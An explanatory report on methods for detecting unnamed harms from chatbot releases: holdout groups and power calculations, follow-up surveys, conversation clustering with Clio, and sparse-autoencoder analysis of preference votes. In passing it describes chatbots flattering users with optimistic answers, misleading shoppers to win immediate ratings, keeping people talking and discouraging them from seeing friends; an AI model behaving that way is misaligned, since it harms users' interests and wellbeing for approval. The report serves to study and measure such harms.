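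Since 2013, Facebook has kept a holdout group of 0.5% of users, chosen at random when they join, who never see ads in their newsfeed. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered users with and without ads between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and some of those who accepted could actually earn the money. From 53,083 answers in 13 countries, the team estimated that the typical user without ads wanted $31.95 and the typical user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

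The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, which is precise by academic standards. But if ads cost each user $1 a month, a study of this size would probably miss it, even though the total for 100 million users would be $1.2 billion a year.

When Twitter began ranking tweets with an algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed the latest tweets first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues used this holdout group to study tweets by legislators in seven countries. In six of them, the algorithm boosted the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. Users couldn't have discovered this from their own feeds, because they couldn't compare them with the feeds they would otherwise have had.

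Neither holdout involved a chatbot, but a chatbot company could keep a holdout group at each major release. If the new version did less visible harm, comparing its users with the holdout group would test for displacement by showing whether those users were worse off in some other way.

### How large and how long a holdout must be

Suppose a new version changes an outcome such as loneliness by d standard deviations, and each group has n people. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n), which measures how much it varies by chance. To limit false alarms to 5%, a researcher ignores differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. A real effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger to pass that threshold 80% of the time. Setting d equal to (1.96 + 0.84)√(2/n) gives

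n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.09 | 1,936 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

The effect in the second row matches the gain in wellbeing when people gave up Facebook for four weeks. The third is about the size of the loss that Zhang and colleagues linked to heavier use of Character.AI. Detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people, so academics can rarely study effects as small as the one in the last row.

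These figures count only people who answer at the end. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 37% of participants completed a second survey after a year. At that rate, a trial would have to enrol about 106,000 people per group to finish with 39,200. Facebook's survey got usable answers from about 4% of the 1.2 million people who saw the invitation. A chatbot company with the same response rate would have to show its survey to about 900,000 people per group. Each group would be only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025.

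Testing many outcomes also raises the number of people needed. If a company compares 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one false alarm even if the new version has no effect. It can demand stronger evidence for each outcome by dividing the 5% by 20, but it then needs about 75,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.02. Or it can treat the first result as tentative and check it on new people.

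Most companies don't wait long enough to find slow effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and companies assume, usually correctly, that later effects will be in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

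But short-term effects sometimes reverse. Facebook took a random group of users and removed some of the signals that kept low-quality posts, such as clickbait, out of their feeds. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another test, Facebook sent some people only the most relevant notifications. At first they spent less time on the site than the comparison group, but after a year they spent more.

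These examples are encouraging because they suggest that companies can eventually lose users' attention by treating them badly. But they can't show how often a harm appears late, because the companies measured activity. A chatbot that harmed people by keeping them talking could score well on this measure after a month and even better after two years.

Long holdouts also require engineers to maintain an old version, and users in the holdout miss any improvements. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies often leave holdouts running for a long time and then end them "without any learning". It recommends starting one only with a clear objective. A company looking for unnamed harms can't say exactly what it expects to find, but it can write down beforehand which broad outcomes it will compare.

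Even a large, long holdout would miss some harms. If the old and new versions make people lonelier by the same amount, the two groups will look the same, so finding that harm requires a comparison with people who don't use the chatbot. A holdout, like an ordinary A/B test, also wouldn't have revealed that the students wanted to get rid of TikTok for the whole campus. And if a company knows that its old chatbot encourages delusions, it would be wrong to leave people on it for a year. The company could fix that fault in both versions, but then the holdout group would no longer be using exactly the old version.

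### Asking again after a few weeks

A cheaper method is to ask the same user twice. The company records her rating when a conversation ends, then asks her weeks later whether she still endorses what she did or came to believe because of it. A company could adapt questions from *Tailored to you* (2026), which asked people who had talked to a chatbot over five days whether telling the chatbot about themselves had been the right decision, whether they regretted it and whether they would do it again.

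Asking users to rate a model again after they learn the outcome can reverse the verdict on it. In an experiment for *RLHS*, 200 people tried to buy a product with help from a shopping chatbot. The experiment compared two models, one trained on ratings given right after a conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Everyone rated the service, then buyers found out whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again.

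| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the models. But the purchases weren't real, and buyers learned the outcome within the same session. Like the man whose assistant talked him out of seeing *Hamilton*, people who decided not to buy learned nothing new.

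Outside the laboratory, researchers have to find out when the outcome of a conversation has occurred. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on subjects such as travel, shopping and homework. When a related email arrives later, such as a hotel confirmation, the extension shows the conversation again and asks whether the person would change the rating. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 of their 182 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

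Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, and lowered it in 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. She had been satisfied with the answer until then, so an immediate rating would have missed the problem.

The overall figures are weak evidence. The team compared five qualities, and only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five independent comparisons, there is about a 23% chance that at least one would be significant by luck. People who start with a high rating also have more room to lower it than to raise it. A company could allow for this by comparing how far ratings fall for two versions of its chatbot. If they fall by 0.2 points for the old version and 0.5 for the new one, only the extra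 0.3 is a reason to suspect the new version.

Asking people again later needn't be very expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes and questioned them again two to three weeks later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75% of those who discussed health, careers or relationships with it said they had followed its advice. They were no better off in the long run than people who had chatted with it casually. But even if split into just two equal groups, a sample of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more.

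People who don't answer are a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 users like a conversation, 370 of them answer a survey a year later, and 74 of those regret what they did. That is 20% of those who answered. If none of the other 630 regret it, the true share is 7.4%, and if all of them do, it is 70.4%. The users whom the chatbot harmed most may be the least likely to reply, so 20% could be too low.

A later rating also can't reveal a harm that has changed the rater's judgment. The man who skipped his sister's wedding may be even surer a month later that he was right. Many of the people in Anthropic's logs who had adopted false beliefs would presumably have endorsed those beliefs in a survey too.

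### Sorting conversations without a list of harms

A company can look for patterns in users' conversations with its chatbot without asking users what went wrong. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic does this with a tool of the same name, short for "Claude insights and observations". A language model first answers a few set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software groups similar embeddings, and a language model gives each group a title and summary. Researchers can then move from a broad group, such as writing assistance, to a narrow one, such as help with a dark comedy.

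Clio groups conversations without needing a list of categories beforehand, so it can turn up behaviour that researchers didn't expect. Sharma and colleagues were already looking for users who treated Claude as an authority, but through Clio's groups they found that some called it "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

Someone still has to choose Clio's questions. Suppose a chatbot subtly discourages people from seeing their friends, in conversations about recipes, homework and holidays. If Clio sorted these conversations by topic, it would split them into three groups. It would put them together only if one of its questions concerned what the chatbot encouraged people to do.

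Privacy rules hide other cases. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio protects users by removing small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million contains about ten cases, and Clio would drop a group made up of them. The company would need a sample of at least five million to reach 50 cases. Even then, a tool that analyzes one conversation at a time can't detect growing isolation in someone's messages over six months.

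### Finding out what users' votes reward

Researchers can also look for unnamed harms before a company trains its chatbot, by studying the votes it will be trained on. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for preferences nobody had thought to test. They took seven datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers or voted on replies, and analyzed them in three steps.

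The team first computed the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in each pair. They then trained a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent each difference using about four of 32 possible features. For each feature, a language model described what examples with high values had in common. Finally, the team estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, adjusting for people's tendency to prefer longer answers.

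| Source of the votes | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, where visitors compare two models | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about people's values | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer without qualifications | +8 |
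| HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic | Gives advice directly instead of asking questions | +7 |

The preference for optimistic answers is the most interesting case, because users seldom complain when an answer leaves out criticism. It is close to sycophancy, which researchers already knew about, but the method detected it even though nobody was using it to look for sycophancy. Optimism may be harmless when someone wants encouragement, but it may be more harmful when she is about to put her savings into a cafe.

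A company can act on such a discovery before release. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users often voted for toxic answers over refusals. When the team relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% on a standard test and general performance did not drop. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies a related technique inside the preference model to find which features go with higher or lower scores.

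The 32 features captured about two-thirds of what an ordinary preference model could predict about the votes, so the rest could include preferences nobody has described. The analysis also finds only correlations. If optimistic answers tend to be better written, people may be voting for the writing. (A chatbot trained on the votes could learn to be optimistic either way.)

Votes between two answers can't measure the effect of a feature that both share. If both always end with an invitation to keep talking, nobody can vote against the invitation. Votes also don't capture everything that affects the user. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits for an answer made people less likely to keep asking questions, but this effect didn't show up in their votes.

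### Comparing two versions of a model

The first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method don't use the votes, so a company could adapt them to compare versions of its chatbot. It would ask the old and new versions the same 10,000 questions, pair up the answers and use the software to list the features that differ most. Meta's moderate version asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A comparison like this might have identified "ends with a question" as a difference even if nobody had thought to count questions.

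Researchers have already used the technique to describe differences between models, though not between successive versions of a model. One of the seven collections contained answers from 21 models, which differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer.

No user has to take part, so a company could do this for every release. But most of the differences will be harmless, and the list can't show which ones matter. A holdout can show that people are sleeping less, but not why. If a holdout showed that people with the new version slept less, engineers could start with the features on the list and test versions that each lacked one of them.

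Prepared questions won't reveal everything a model does with real people. A chatbot that remembers its users might discourage them from seeing friends, but only after weeks of conversation. To detect that, the company would have to compare long conversation histories from people randomly assigned to each version of the chatbot.

### Letting outsiders look

Almost all of these methods need data that only the company has, and the company may not want to know the results. Outside researchers have less reason to avoid them, but they depend on what the company releases. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) used a large dataset about links on Facebook and found two periods in which the quality of the news people engaged with fell and the gap between political camps widened. Engagement rose in the first period and fell in the second, so a company watching engagement might have worried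 only about the second.

The researchers link the two periods to major updates of Facebook's newsfeed. They couldn't show that the updates caused the changes, because they had no holdout, a group of users who kept the old feed. Facebook could have created one and settled the question, so outsiders would learn much more from access to experiments than from records of what users did.

Researchers can get some data without the company's help by recruiting users to install a browser extension. Milli and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues did it with eight chatbot users. Both samples are far too small to detect small effects on wellbeing.

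Joint studies by companies and academics solve the problem of getting enough participants. Most of the team behind the Facebook ads study worked at Meta at the time, alongside academics from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. But the company can still influence which results the public sees. Meta's staff helped publish the ads study, which found no measurable harm, but according to court filings the company stopped its Mercury study after finding a link between taking a break from Facebook and better moods. Two studies aren't enough to establish a pattern, and Twitter's researchers did publish their awkward finding about political parties. If companies had to register every long-term experiment when it starts, outsiders could at least see which results were never published.

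### Whether a difference is a harm

These methods find differences between groups, but somebody still has to judge whether a difference is a harm. For example, people who see more ads may buy more things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the ads may have saved them from searching, or may have led them to buy things they didn't need. More time spent on a site is just as ambiguous.

Even the size of a difference can depend on how researchers measure it. When Huszár and colleagues compared politicians one by one, they found no link between a politician's party and how much the algorithm boosted their tweets. The right's advantage appeared only when they measured the combined audience of each party's tweets. Their results for news also depended on which media bias ratings they used. A Conservative might add that the algorithm was simply showing people tweets they liked.

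The objection is correct, but it applies to what happens after detection. People could argue about whether Twitter's algorithm was unfair only after someone had measured what it did. Once a company has detected a difference, it could explain it to a random sample of the people affected and ask whether they mind. If the new chatbot causes users to sleep 20 minutes less a night, they might decide it isn't worth the lost sleep, or they might be glad of the companionship. This check would still miss some harms, because users can endorse a change that hurts their families, and the families should have a say too.

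### Privacy and paternalism

A company that studies its users' sleep and friendships is watching them, even if it does so to protect them. Removing names from a summary doesn't always protect the person it describes, and *CLIOPATRA* shows how someone could extract private information from the kind of summaries Clio produces. Users may also not know they are in an experiment. Nobody in Facebook's holdout had asked to join it, and the ads study did not go through an ethics review board, although its survey participants consented.

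The methods differ greatly in how much they intrude. A holdout survey needs only a person's group and her answers to a few questions, so nobody has to read her conversations. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension kept browsing records on the user's computer and, when a follow-up question appeared, asked permission to share only the relevant sites visited since the original conversation. Most participants had few concerns, though one found the research "a bit personal". Asking permission can skew the sample, since people who refuse may differ from those who agree, but a company can start with a survey and ask for conversations only if it finds a problem.

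A company can measure a chatbot's effects on people without forbidding anything, so measurement need not be paternalistic. If the company finds that late-night conversations make people lose sleep, it can tell them and offer a setting that ends conversations at midnight. Adults can then decide for themselves how to use the chatbot. A company that chooses versions by how long people stay is already influencing their behaviour, without telling them what it has found. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings for disempowering conversations might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. The charge of paternalism is stronger when a company removes something that users understand and still want, as happened to some of Replika's subscribers.

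### When the measure becomes a target

The third objection applies this report's theory to the survey itself. If a company starts choosing versions of its AI by a survey of loneliness, it will favour those that lower the survey score. Some will make people less lonely, but others will only make them report less loneliness. The remaining harms will then be ones the survey doesn't measure.

Companies already find that a metric can stop being a good predictor once a team has to raise it. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a case in which people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. A team that has to raise the seven-day figure can send everyone a notification on the seventh day. The figure goes up, but it no longer predicts whether people will be active after 60 days.

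Chance would mislead a company even if nobody tried to game the survey. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year. If none of the new versions affected loneliness, about 250 would still show a statistically significant reduction in it. A company that released those 250 could report each one as an improvement without having made anyone less lonely.

How bad this gets depends on where the company uses the measure. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues distinguish four uses of a metric: as a goal for the whole company, as a team goal pursued over 6 to 12 months and checked with a holdout, as a test for releasing a feature, or as part of the formula that ranks each post. The formula applies the most pressure because it uses the metric millions of times a day. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop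 already used surveys about individual posts to train models that predict users' answers. One platform's predictions typically correlated only about 0.2 with the real answers, so many posts could score well without pleasing users.

The best response is to keep some measures out of training, ranking and routine release decisions. OpenAI's results for emotional reliance show why, since clinicians found a much smaller improvement than automated tests that used the same guides as the training. Keeping broad measures out of routine decisions may lose little useful information, because Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect wellbeing enough to show up in a typical experiment.

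A measure protects people only if someone acts on it, and acting on it always gives the company some information about how to score well on it, though that information can be limited. Suppose outside researchers choose the survey questions, keep them from the product teams, and compare a holdout group with users of the current version once a year. If they tell the company only whether people are worse off, it gets one yes-or-no answer a year, which is too little to train a chatbot on but enough to make engineers look for a cause. Once the engineers think they have fixed it, the researchers can check the new version with questions the company has never seen.
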